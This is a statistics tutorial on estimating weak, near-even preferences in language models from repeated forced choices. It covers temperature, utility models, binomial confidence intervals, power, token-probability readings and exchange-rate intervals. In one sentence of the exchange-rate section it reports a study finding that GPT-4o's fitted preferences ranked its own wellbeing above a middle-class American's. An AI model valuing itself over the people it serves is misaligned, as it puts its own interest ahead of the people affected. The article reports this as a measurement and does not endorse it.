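# Confidence intervals for near-zero preferences in sampled language model outputs

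## What a weak preference is in a sampled model

To find out what values a large language model has learned in training, researchers often make it choose between two options and repeat the question many times. They treat how often it picks each option as a measure of its preferences. The options have included moral dilemmas, transplant patients, countries and human lives. Counts near 50 to 50, which are common for hard moral questions, are harder to interpret than a count like 97 to 3.

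Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it is worse to break a promise to a friend or to hide the friend's small theft from an employer. This is a *forced choice*, a question that allows only two answers. In 100 repetitions, the model picks the broken promise 52 times. A fair coin gives 52 or more heads in 100 tosses about 38% of the time, so the count is consistent with no preference. It is about as consistent with a long-run rate of 55%, which would produce 52 or fewer such answers in about 31% of experiments. Even a model that slightly prefers the other answer, picking the broken promise 45% of the time, would pick it 52 or more times in about one experiment in ten.

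The long-run percentage is the *choice probability*, the probability that a model picks a given option when asked a fixed question at a fixed temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the answers are. A *weak preference* is a choice probability that differs slightly from one half. *Indifference* means no preference between the two options once the researcher has accounted for answer order and wording. The 52 in the example is only an estimate of the choice probability because it is subject to *sampling noise*, the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

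### How a model draws an answer

Language models work with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters such as "1". Given a prompt, a model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula named the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process starts again on the longer text. With $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $\tau$ for the temperature, the probability of drawing $v$ is

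$$P(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w/\tau}}$$

A high temperature pulls the probabilities together and a low one pushes them apart. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the token with the highest score. If the prompt demands a bare "1" or "2", only two logits matter, and the formula shrinks to the logistic function of their difference:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\tau}},\qquad d=z_1-z_2$$

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, use this at temperature 1 to read a preference from the logits without sampling any answers. Ignoring all the other tokens makes little difference in a well-built forced choice. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, and the tokens "1" and "2" together held an average of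 98.4% to 99.99% of the probability, depending on the model.

A choice probability of 52% at temperature 1 corresponds to a logit difference of 0.08. The table applies the formula to that difference and to a much larger one.

| Temperature | Logit difference 0.08 | Logit difference 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 67% |
| 1 | 52% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 69% | nearly 100% |
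| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 0, the model gives the higher-scoring option every time, however small the gap. A hundred identical answers at that setting therefore show which option scores higher, but not by how much.

The formula covers answers that the first token settles. Many models write some text before they choose, and the options' probabilities then depend on that text. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) handles this case by taking the options' probabilities at the first token that decides between them and averaging these over many runs. Sun and Zhang prove that, over endless repetitions, this average equals the share of runs that choose each option, provided that the software samples at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. The average is also a less noisy estimate than a count of answers. In their test on simulated shoppers, it needed about a twentieth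 of the computation that counting did.

If every run has already settled on an option before its decisive token, each token probability is close to 0 or 1 and carries no more information than the answer itself. This may well be usual for models that reason at length before answering. A choice probability of 52% would then mean that 52% of the reasoning texts lead to the first option.

Studies that varied the temperature have mostly found stable rankings. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted numerical scores to the forced choices of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the scores correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) varied the temperature of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 0 to 1, which moved countries in a ranking of 15 by an average of at most about half a place. Both results describe whole rankings, and a single pair near 50% can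 change sides without affecting them much. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared choices between two transplant patients at temperatures 0, 1 and 2. The favoured patient usually stayed the same, but for every model the majority flipped in the same two cases, one where patient B had one more alcoholic drink per day and one where patient B had one more dependent. When the answer is a single token, temperature cannot change which option has the true majority, so flips like these probably come from sampling noise or from text written before the answer.

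When a question has more than two possible answers, temperature shifts the average answer as well as the spread. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) compared simulated survey answers with human ones and found larger errors at lower temperatures. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that low temperatures made the answers to several survey items collapse, while high temperatures produced more invalid answers. It concludes that no temperature is the natural one.

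Researchers can no longer choose the temperature for some of the newest models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, and Claude Opus 5 reasons before answering unless the user turns this off. The guide also says that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. In *GPT-5 models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that one GPT-5 model accepts only temperature 1. Another post there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 with reasoning off as accepting a temperature setting. Researchers also can't always read the logits directly. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Claude because it does not provide token probabilities, and they ran their five models with reasoning disabled.

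A choice probability is therefore defined for a particular model version, prompt, temperature and reasoning setting (on or off), not for "the model's preference for keeping promises" in general. Changing any of these may change the probability, and a probability close to one half may move to the other side of it.

### Action likelihood and the MoralChoice survey

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, worked out how to get from a model's text to a choice probability, and later work such as *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) still uses their definitions. They start from the fact that many texts express the same choice. "1", "The first one" and "I would keep the promise" may all mean one thing. The *action likelihood* adds up the probabilities of all of them:

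$$p_\theta(a_k\mid x)=\sum_{s\,\in\, c(a_k)} p_\theta(s\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the scenario with its possible actions, $a_k$ is one of the actions, $c(a_k)$ is the set of all texts $s$ that express a preference for it, and $\theta$ is the model. Nobody can list every such text, so Scherrer and colleagues draw $M$ answers at temperature 1, use a set of rules to match them to actions, and take the share of answers for each action as the estimate.

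The *marginal action likelihood* extends this to several ways of asking:

$$p_\theta(a_k\mid \mathcal{Z}(x))=\sum_{z\,\in\,\mathcal{Z}} p_\theta(a_k\mid z(x))\,p(z)$$

Each $z$ is a question form, meaning one wording or format of the same question, and $p(z)$ is the weight the analyst gives it. There is no natural set of weights, since choosing one would require knowing how typical users phrase such questions. The authors warn that different weights can lead to different conclusions. They gave equal weight to six forms, made from three templates with the two actions printed in both orders.

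The MoralChoice survey has 687 scenarios with a clear answer (a driver approaches a pedestrian who is crossing the street) and 680 without one (a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life). It covered 28 models, with 5 draws for each of six question forms in the clear scenarios and 10 in the ambiguous ones. An ambiguous scenario therefore has at most 60 answers per model, and a marginal action likelihood of 52% means 31 answers against 29. The researchers entered 0.5 wherever a model gave no valid answer to a question form, so some values of exactly one half are not measurements.

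In the clear scenarios, most models picked the commonsense action. In the ambiguous ones, most were uncertain, but seven models, including GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Google's text-bison-001, showed a definite preference, with splits averaging roughly 80 to 20. The paper suggests that training on human preferences gave most of these seven a preference that carried over to dilemmas with no agreed answer. All 28 models are from an earlier generation, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

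The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which for two options runs from 0 bits when a model always gives the same answer to 1 bit at an even split. An 80 to 20 split has an entropy of about 0.7 bits. Entropy measures weak preferences poorly because it barely changes near an even split. For example, a choice probability of 52% gives an entropy of 0.999 bits, and 60 answers are too few to distinguish that from 1 bit.

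It is more useful for finding out why a marginal action likelihood is near one half. Scherrer and colleagues compute the average entropy within each question form and, separately, a consistency score for how well the forms agree. With equal weights and entropy in bits, their definitions imply

$$\text{consistency}=1-(\text{marginal entropy}-\text{average entropy within forms})$$

A model that answers 50 to 50 under every form has a marginal entropy, an entropy within forms and a consistency of 1. A model that always picks the action listed first also has a marginal action likelihood of 50% and a marginal entropy of 1, but its entropy within forms and its consistency are both 0. Some of the smallest models came close to one of these patterns, even in the clear scenarios. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 gave confident answers that changed with the order of the actions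 and with the template. The smallest Google and BigScience models gave uncertain answers under every form.

### Utilities behind the frequencies

A choice probability describes one pair of options. To compare many options at once, researchers assign each a *latent utility*, a number chosen so that the differences between numbers predict the choice probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues use a model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome $x$ has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The model picks $x$ over $y$ whenever the utility of $x$ happens to come out higher, which gives

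$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi(\delta/\omega),\qquad \delta=\mu(x)-\mu(y),\qquad \omega^2=\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the two mean utilities, $\omega$ is the standard deviation of their combined noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A choice probability of 52% corresponds to $\delta/\omega = 0.05$. Choices between a single pair of options determine only this ratio. A difference of 1 with noise of 20 gives the same 52% as a difference of 0.05 with noise of 1, so a weak preference can mean that the two options have nearly equal value or that the choices between them are very erratic.

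The other common choice replaces $\Phi$ with the logistic function, which gives the Bradley–Terry model, $P(x\succ y)=1/(1+e^{-(u_x-u_y)})$. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, point out that the softmax already has this form. Drawing a token by softmax is equivalent to adding random noise from a particular distribution to each logit and taking the largest, with temperature as the scale of the noise. This equivalence is exact for tokens, so the logit of "1" is a utility for printing "1". Treating it as a utility for keeping promises is a further assumption, as Wasson and colleagues concede about their own first-token readings.

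The choice of curve hardly matters for weak preferences. Near one half, Thurstone's curve and the logistic curve are both almost straight lines, with slopes of 0.40 and 0.25, and they differ only in the unit of measurement. They diverge for stronger preferences. A 99% choice implies a utility difference 46 times as large as a 52% choice under Thurstone's model, and 57 times as large under the logistic model.

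A single scale has to fit all the pairs, and the fit tends to fail first where preferences are weak. Jaipersaud and Creager fitted Bradley–Terry scales to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's choices between goals and between harms. The scales got the direction right for 99% of the goal pairs and 98% of the harm pairs, and the few errors were among the least decisive comparisons. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any ranking fits at all. They collected 60 sets of choices, each covering all 21 pairings of seven moral principles. In 36 sets, a single ranking agreed with the majority choice in every pair, but only 8 sets had a ranking that held with at least 90% probability in every pair. DeepSeek V3.2 had a consistent ranking in 9 of its 12 sets, but none met the 90% standard.

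### Four sources of an even split

A total near 50% can arise in at least four ways. The table shows made-up probabilities of choosing option X in two scenarios, with X printed first or second.

| | Scenario 1, X first | Scenario 1, X second | Scenario 2, X first | Scenario 2, X second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weak preference | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
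| Position effect | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Opposite preferences | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

A researcher who spreads 100 answers evenly over the four columns and reports only the total could get 52 in any of these rows. Separate counts for each column would reveal the position effect and the opposite preferences, even with only 25 answers per column. They would not distinguish indifference from a weak preference, which takes far more answers or a different kind of test.

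A *position effect* is a change in the model's choice caused by which option comes first. A model that shows one may still be indifferent between the options. Mazeika and colleagues argue that some models express indifference by always picking A when the question doesn't allow "neither" as an answer, and they found that averaging over both orders made their utility models fit better. On that reading, the third row of the table shows indifference.

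Jaipersaud and Creager note that averaging logit differences and averaging probabilities give different results. Suppose a model picks X 98% of the time when X comes first and 10% when it comes second. Averaging the probabilities gives 54%, while averaging the logit differences and converting the result back to a probability gives 70%. With two orders, both methods always agree on which option is ahead, but here the first gives a weak preference for X and the second a fairly clear one.

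Opposite preferences that cancel are harder to notice, because a researcher has to look at the scenarios one by one. Wasson and colleagues found a related problem, in which averaging produced an apparent ranking rather than an apparent tie. They used six blocks of scenarios, from severe violations to mild ones, and two presentation orders. When they averaged the twelve probabilities for each pair of principles, four of the five models showed a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the twelve sets behind it. Part of the variation may be legitimate, since the blocks contain different acts and the severity ratings within a block differ by up to about one point on a five-point scale. An average of 50% over such blocks could be accurate and still differ from the model's probability in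 every scenario.

### What a confidence interval promises

If a model chooses one option in 52 of 100 answers, the usual methods give a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 62%. The 95% is how often the method produces an interval that contains the true choice probability. If a thousand laboratories each asked the same model the same question 100 times and computed an interval this way, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true probability, but no laboratory could tell from its own data whether its interval was one of them.

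To say that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 42% and 62%, we would need a judgement, made before seeing the data, about which values were plausible. The ordinary interval doesn't include one, though people often read it this way. Another common misreading is that an interval that includes 50% shows indifference. The interval in the example also includes 45% and 60%, so it doesn't rule out any of these values.

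The guarantee also covers only the noise that the calculation assumes, which is independent draws from one fixed choice probability. With the position effect from the table, if the researcher always prints X first, X wins 95 times in 100 and the interval runs from about 89% to 98%. That interval is fine as a statement about that prompt but badly wrong as a statement about whether the model prefers X, and another ten thousand answers to the same prompt would only make it narrower. Wasson and colleagues read probabilities directly from the tokens, so they had no sampling noise, and an interval for any one of their prompts would have no width. Yet when they reversed the order of the two violations, the ranking of the principles, or the pattern of inconsistencies where no ranking existed, changed in 26 of 30 cases.

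## Intervals for an even or nearly even split

Sampling noise is the easiest part of the uncertainty to calculate, because it depends only on the choice probability and the number of answers. Take the question about the broken promise and the hidden theft again. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the model picks the broken promise on draw $i$ and 0 if it picks the theft, and let $p$ be the choice probability. The mean of $X_i$ is $p$. Its variance is the mean of $X_i^2$ minus $p^2$, and since $X_i^2$ equals $X_i$, this comes to $p-p^2=p(1-p)$. The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of picks in $n$ draws has a variance of $np(1-p)$, and the observed share $\hat p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed share and the true choice probability:

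$$\text{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is largest at an even split and barely changes nearby. At 60% it is only 2% smaller than at 50%. For any nearly even split it is therefore about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about $1/\sqrt n$. That is 10 percentage points with 100 answers, 5 with 400 and 1 with 10,000.

### Four intervals for one count

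The formula contains $p$, which the researcher doesn't know. The usual textbook method, the *Wald interval*, puts the observed share in its place:

$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The Wald interval treats $\hat p$ as normally distributed, which the central limit theorem justifies only for large $n$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this interval for model evaluations with many questions. It fails most visibly when a model gives the same answer every time. After ten identical answers, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width.

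The *Wilson interval* avoids this by leaving $p$ inside the standard error. It contains every value of $p$ for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at that same value of $p$. Squaring this condition gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the limits. For $x$ picks in $n$ answers and $z=1.96$, they are

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\pm\frac{z\sqrt n}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

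At an exactly even split this shrinks to $0.5\pm z/(2\sqrt{n+z^2})$, which is the Wald interval for a sample with about four more answers.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the choice probability at which $x$ or more picks would occur in 2.5% of experiments, and its upper limit is the probability at which $x$ or fewer would. The *Jeffreys interval* is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a weighting of the possible values of $p$ before any data. This prior counts as much as half an answer for each option. Combining it with the data gives a Beta distribution with parameters $x+\tfrac12$ and $n-x+\tfrac12$, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

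| Method | 5 of 10 | 52 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 19.0% to 81.0% | 42.2% to 61.8% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 23.7% to 76.3% | 42.3% to 61.5% | 72.2% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 18.7% to 81.3% | 41.8% to 62.1% | 69.2% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 22.4% to 77.6% | 42.3% to 61.6% | 78.3% to 100% |

The MoralChoice survey drew ten answers per question form in its ambiguous scenarios, so ten is a realistic sample size. Even the narrowest interval for five of ten includes 25% and 75%, so that count is consistent with a model that favours one option three to one. With 100 answers, the interval endpoints from the four methods agree to within one percentage point.

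A narrow interval is only useful if it contains the true value as often as its stated confidence level. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the 95% Wald interval does so. When the true probability is 50%, the interval contains it in 89.1% of experiments with 10 answers, 95.1% with 17, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. Coverage rises and falls like this because counts are whole numbers. With ten answers, the Wald interval includes 50% only when the count is between 3 and 7, which happens 89.1% of the time. The other three intervals also include 50% at counts of 2 and 8, which raises their coverage to 97.9%. With ten answers, no method that treats the two options alike can have coverage between 89.1% and 97.9% at a true probability of 50%.

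These differences can affect whether a study reports a preference. If a model picks an option 14 times in 40, the Wald interval ends at 49.8% and the Wilson interval at 50.5%, so only the Wald interval excludes an even split. With 40 answers per question, the Wald interval would wrongly indicate a preference in about 8% of indifferent models, and the Wilson interval in about 4%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods by simulation. They drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 answers from each, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 answers, the 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the observed answers to see how much their average varies, also contained it too rarely. Wilson intervals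 and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated confidence level at every size.

The 92.5% is an average over all success rates, however, and the Wald interval does worst near 0 and 1. At a true probability of 50% and 100 answers, the Wald and Wilson intervals both contain the true value 94.3% of the time, because they exclude 50% at the same counts (40 or fewer, 60 or more). The choice of method hardly matters for a single nearly even split with 100 answers. But researchers rarely know beforehand which pairs will be nearly even, and Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a sample size above which the Wald interval is always safe. Using the Wilson interval throughout is simpler, and standard software such as SciPy's `binomtest` function calculates it.

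Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 answers. For larger samples, they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval because it is simpler. The best-known form of the Agresti–Coull interval adds two answers for each option and then applies the Wald formula. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%, with a wider interval as a result. It still makes sense for a study that must guarantee at least 95% coverage at every possible choice probability.

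A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, so a 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Bowyer and colleagues add that the same approach gives the probability that one model outperforms another. It works equally well for comparing two options. If every value of $p$ was equally plausible beforehand, then after 52 picks in 100 there is about a 65% probability that $p$ is above one half and a 35% probability that it is below. The probability of exact indifference is zero, because a prior spread over a continuous range gives no single value a positive probability.

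### Weak preferences on different scales

So far, weak preferences have had the widest intervals. This is true of choice probabilities, but many studies report utilities instead. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two utilities equals the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. To convert a standard error to this scale, we multiply it by the slope of the log-odds curve, $1/(p(1-p))$, which gives

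$$\text{SE(log-odds)}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is now in the denominator instead of the numerator, so the standard error is smallest at an even split. The table shows both scales for 100 answers. The last column divides the standard error of the log-odds by the log-odds.

| Choice probability | SE of the probability | Log-odds | SE of the log-odds | SE relative to log-odds |
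|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | 0 | 0.20 | no limit |
| 52% | 0.050 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 0.049 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.040 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.022 | 2.94 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

The standard error on the probability scale is more than twice as large at 50% as at 95%. On the log-odds scale it is less than half as large, because a single answer changes the log-odds more near 0% or 100%. Going from 50 picks in 100 to 51 raises the estimated log-odds by 0.04, while going from 95 to 96 raises them by 0.23. If all 100 answers agree, the estimated log-odds are infinite.

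On Thurstone's scale, which Mazeika and colleagues used for their utilities, the standard error also grows with the strength of the preference, but less steeply. With 100 answers, it is 0.13 at 50% and 0.21 at 95%. The standard error of $\arcsin\sqrt{\hat p}$ is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$ whatever the choice probability, so with 100 answers it is about 0.05 for both weak and strong preferences.

A study can therefore truthfully report wide or narrow intervals for its weak preferences, depending on the unit, but the choice of unit does not change the evidence for a preference. The Wilson limits for 52 of 100 are 42.3% and 61.5%, or −0.31 and 0.47 in log-odds. The log-odds interval contains 0 because the percentage interval contains 50%.

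On all of these scales, the interval stays about the same width as the preference approaches zero, so its width relative to the preference grows without limit. With 100 answers, the standard error is 2.5 times the distance from an even split at 52%, 5 times at 51% and 50 times at 50.1%. This does little harm if a study only reports choice probabilities, but it does a great deal of harm if the study divides by a near-zero utility difference, as exchange rate calculations can.

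### How many answers a weak preference needs

A study's *power* is its probability of detecting a preference of a given size. Miller recommends calculating it before collecting data to find out whether an evaluation can test the hypothesis. A common target is 80% power at the 5% level, which means that the 95% interval should exclude an even split in four out of five experiments when a preference of that size exists.

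For the interval to exclude 50%, the observed share has to be at least 1.96 standard errors away from it. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its own mean minus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time, so the true choice probability has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. The total is 2.80 standard errors of about $1/(2\sqrt n)$ each, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.4}{|p-0.5|}\right)^2$$

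| True choice probability | Answers for 80% power | Power with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 196 | 54% |
| 55% | about 784 | 18% |
| 52% | about 4,900 | 8% |
| 51% | about 19,600 | 6% |

Halving a preference's distance from an even split quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. With 100 answers, a perfectly indifferent model would appear to have a preference in 5.7% of experiments. The last two figures for 100 answers are close to this, so a study of that size would be nearly useless for detecting a 52% preference.

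When such a study does find a preference, the result is misleading. With 100 answers, only a count of at least 60 or at most 40 excludes an even split. If the true preference is 52%, any significant result is therefore at least five times as far from 50% as the true value, and about one in seven significant results points the wrong way. If a small study reports only its significant pairs, the true preferences are probably weaker than the published ones.

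Wasson and colleagues gave five models 126 pairs of moral violations, each in two orders, for a total of 1,260 prompts. If they had sampled answers, they would have needed about 6.2 million in total for 80% power to detect a 52% preference on each prompt.

### Reading token probabilities instead

Wasson and colleagues avoided this by reading the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" directly. They ran Llama 4 on their own hardware and took its scores from a single pass. The commercial services returned only the most probable tokens (5 for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, 8 for Grok and 20 for Gemini), so the researchers divided each label's probability by the sum of the two. The shortened lists should do no harm when the split is nearly even, since both labels are then likely to be at the top. The researchers also set the commercial models' temperature to 1 to get unscaled probabilities.

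A single reading of the token probabilities gives the choice probability without sampling. Distinguishing a choice probability of 50.1% from an even split by sampling, with 80% power, would take almost two million answers. Readings may still vary slightly on hosted models. Anthropic warns that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, which suggests that a service does not always compute exactly the same scores for the same prompt, so it is worth repeating a few readings to check.

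Without sampling noise, testing whether the choice probability is exactly one half serves no purpose, because two computed scores will almost never be equal. The researcher has to decide how large a difference matters. Wasson and colleagues applied two standards to their rankings, a bare majority and 90%, but neither separates a weak preference from indifference, since a bare majority includes 50.1% along with 99% and the 90% standard includes only strong preferences. Making that distinction requires an indifference margin, which the researcher can then use to test for equivalence.

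How much a difference matters also depends on how people use the model. A model that chooses one option with probability 50.1% at temperature 1 will, on average, choose it 2 more times than the other in 1,000 answers, which hardly anyone would notice. In a product that runs the same prompt at temperature 0, the model will choose that option every time.

Reading token probabilities also helps when a study averages over many questions. Miller splits the variance of such an average into a part from selecting the questions and a part from sampling the answers. In his example, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each question gets one answer, so sampling causes two thirds of the variance. Asking every question twice removes a third of the total variance, asking four times removes half, and reading the token probabilities removes the full two thirds. The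 gain is larger for hard dilemmas, because sampling causes more than 99% of the variance if all the choice probabilities lie between 45% and 55%.

Lowering the temperature can reduce sampling noise without drawing more samples, but Miller advises against it unless the study is about the lower temperature. In the same example, temperature 0 triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. For dilemmas where the model's probability of choosing an option is between 45% and 55%, that variance would rise about 300-fold.

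### Models that reason before they answer

If a model writes a reasoning text $r$ before it answers, the probability that it finally prints "1" is an average over all the texts it might have written:

$$p=\sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{“1”}\mid r)$$

There are far too many possible texts to sum over. Reading the token probability at the end of one run gives only $P(\text{“1”}\mid r)$ for the text the model wrote, and this can be close to 100% even if half of all texts lead to the other answer. The researcher therefore has to sample texts, and the sample sizes in the table above apply again. Each draw also takes more computation. If a model writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, 4,900 draws require about 4.9 million tokens for a single prompt.

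Averaging the final token probabilities across runs, as Sun and Zhang do, can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the reasoning leaves the model at 30% for the first option in half of the runs and at 70% in the other half. These probabilities have a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the printed answers, so about a sixth as many runs give the same precision. This advantage disappears if the reasoning always leaves the model at 0% or 100%.

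Wasson and colleagues had to disable reasoning to read the models' token probabilities, and they acknowledge that models can give different answers when they elaborate first. Many users never use these models with reasoning disabled. For someone using a reasoning model, 200 sampled answers with an interval of ±7 points may be more informative than an exact figure from the same model without reasoning.

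Jaipersaud and Creager similarly distinguish a "logit view", based on the answer tokens, from a "sampling view", based on classifying open-ended responses. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's single-token choice predicted almost perfectly which tool call it then made. This is encouraging for token readings, although it comes from one model and a setting in which the model stated its choice before acting. Buchanan and Foster plan to estimate models' attitudes to financial risk from both logits and sampled choices, which would allow a more direct comparison, but they have not yet reported results.

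Open-ended responses add another source of error because someone has to decide which option each response favours, a task researchers usually give to another language model, the judge. If the judge confuses the two options equally often in both directions, an even split stays even and real preferences look slightly weaker. One-sided errors are worse because they can make an indifferent model appear to have a preference. Suppose a model is indifferent, and the judge labels 4% of the responses for the theft as responses for the broken promise but never makes the opposite mistake. The recorded probability of choosing the broken promise is then 52%, and drawing more responses will not correct it. Hand-checking 100 of the responses for the theft would estimate the judge's 4% error rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so even detecting the error takes a fairly large check.

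## Exchange rates and why their intervals can be unbounded

Besides choice probabilities, some studies calculate an *exchange rate*, the quantity of one good that has the same fitted utility as one unit of another. The best-known examples are from Mazeika and colleagues, who report that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. Researchers calculate such a rate by dividing a difference between two groups by a slope, which measures how strongly fitted utility depends on the number of lives saved. If the slope could be zero, the rate could be any size, and a valid interval for it has no upper limit.

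### From choices to a rate

Mazeika and colleagues show the model two outcomes, for instance 600 Christians or 500 Muslims saved from a terminal illness, and ask which implied state of the world it would prefer. They never ask it for an exchange rate. The model answers "A" or "B" ten times with the outcomes in each order, for 20 answers per pair.

Twenty answers give little information about a single pair, since the Wilson interval for an even split is 30% to 70%. Mazeika and colleagues also ran their method on a made-up model that answered at random. It seemed to favour one option of each pair with an average confidence of 58.7%, almost exactly what 20 tosses of a fair coin produce. The average for GPT-4o was 90.3%.

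The precision comes from combining pairs. For $m$ outcomes, the method compares roughly $2m\log_2 m$ pairs by default, so 100 outcomes need about 1,330 of the 4,950 possible pairs. After a random start, it prioritizes pairs of outcomes with close fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. Each of the 100 outcomes appears in about 27 pairs, which together give about 530 answers. By a rough calculation, the standard error of each outcome's utility is then at least 0.05, in units of the noise $\omega$ in Thurstone's model.

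The fitted utilities then go into a second calculation. For each good $X$, such as lives saved in one country, the researchers fit a curve through the utilities of different quantities $N$:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

Because $\ln 1=0$, the intercept $b_X$ is the utility of a single unit. The slope $a_X$ is the gain in utility each time the quantity grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, so every tenfold increase adds $2.3\,a_X$. To find the number $r$ of lives from group $j$ that equal one life from group $i$, we set the two utilities equal, $a_j\ln r+b_j=b_i$, and solve:

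$$r=\exp\left(\frac{b_i-b_j}{a_j}\right)$$

The formula for the reverse rate, how many lives from group $i$ equal one from group $j$, has $a_i$ in the denominator. The two rates are exact reciprocals only if the slopes are equal. Mazeika and colleagues make their rates reciprocal by "combining forward and backward comparisons", but their description of this step doesn't include a formula. Unequal slopes also make the rate depend on the quantity. Suppose one Japanese life equals 10 American lives, and the slopes are 1 for Japanese lives and 0.5 for American lives. Ten Japanese lives would then equal 1,000 American lives, a rate of 100 instead of 10.

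For GPT-4o, the paper reports exchange rates of about 10 American lives for one Japanese life and about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. American lives also ranked below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In a separate experiment with years of healthy life, GPT-4o's preferences placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The paper's text gives no intervals for the exchange rates.

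A rate of 10 only means that the difference $b_i-b_j$ is 2.3 times the slope. With $\omega=1$, a model with a slope of 0.5 has a difference of 1.15 and picks one Japanese life over one American life 87% of the time. A model with a slope of 0.05 has a difference of 0.115 and does so 55% of the time. Both models have the same exchange rate, but the first has a strong preference between the groups, while the second has a weak one and is also nearly indifferent to how many people it saves.

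### Two weak preferences with opposite effects

An exchange rate therefore involves two preferences, either of which can be weak. The preference between groups, for instance one Japanese life against one American life, determines the numerator $d=b_i-b_j$. The preference between quantities, such as ten American lives against one, determines the denominator $a$.

If $d$ is close to zero and the slope is clearly positive, the exchange rate is close to 1 and its interval is narrow, which makes it easier to show that a model treats two groups alike. If the slope is close to zero, the interval can be enormous even when $d$ is known quite precisely. When a model's choices don't depend on whether it saves one person or a thousand, there is no meaningful exchange rate, because no number of people from one group will make up for a preference for the other.

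Suppose the estimates of $d$ and $a$ are independent and each has a standard error of 0.1, which is realistic for a study of the size described above. With $\omega=1$, a difference of 0.2 means the model picks one life from group $i$ over one from group $j$ 58% of the time. A slope of 1.0 means it picks ten lives over one from the same group 99% of the time, and a slope of 0.15 means it does so 64% of the time.

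The usual way to get an interval for a ratio is the *delta method*. It treats the ratio as a straight-line function of its two parts near the estimate, so that ordinary rules for adding variances apply. For the log of the exchange rate, $\theta=d/a$, this gives

$$\text{SE}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\sqrt{s_d^2+\hat\theta^2 s_a^2}}{|\hat a|}$$

where $s_d$ and $s_a$ are the standard errors of the difference and the slope. The interval is $\hat\theta\pm1.96$ standard errors, and exponentiating both ends converts it to a rate.

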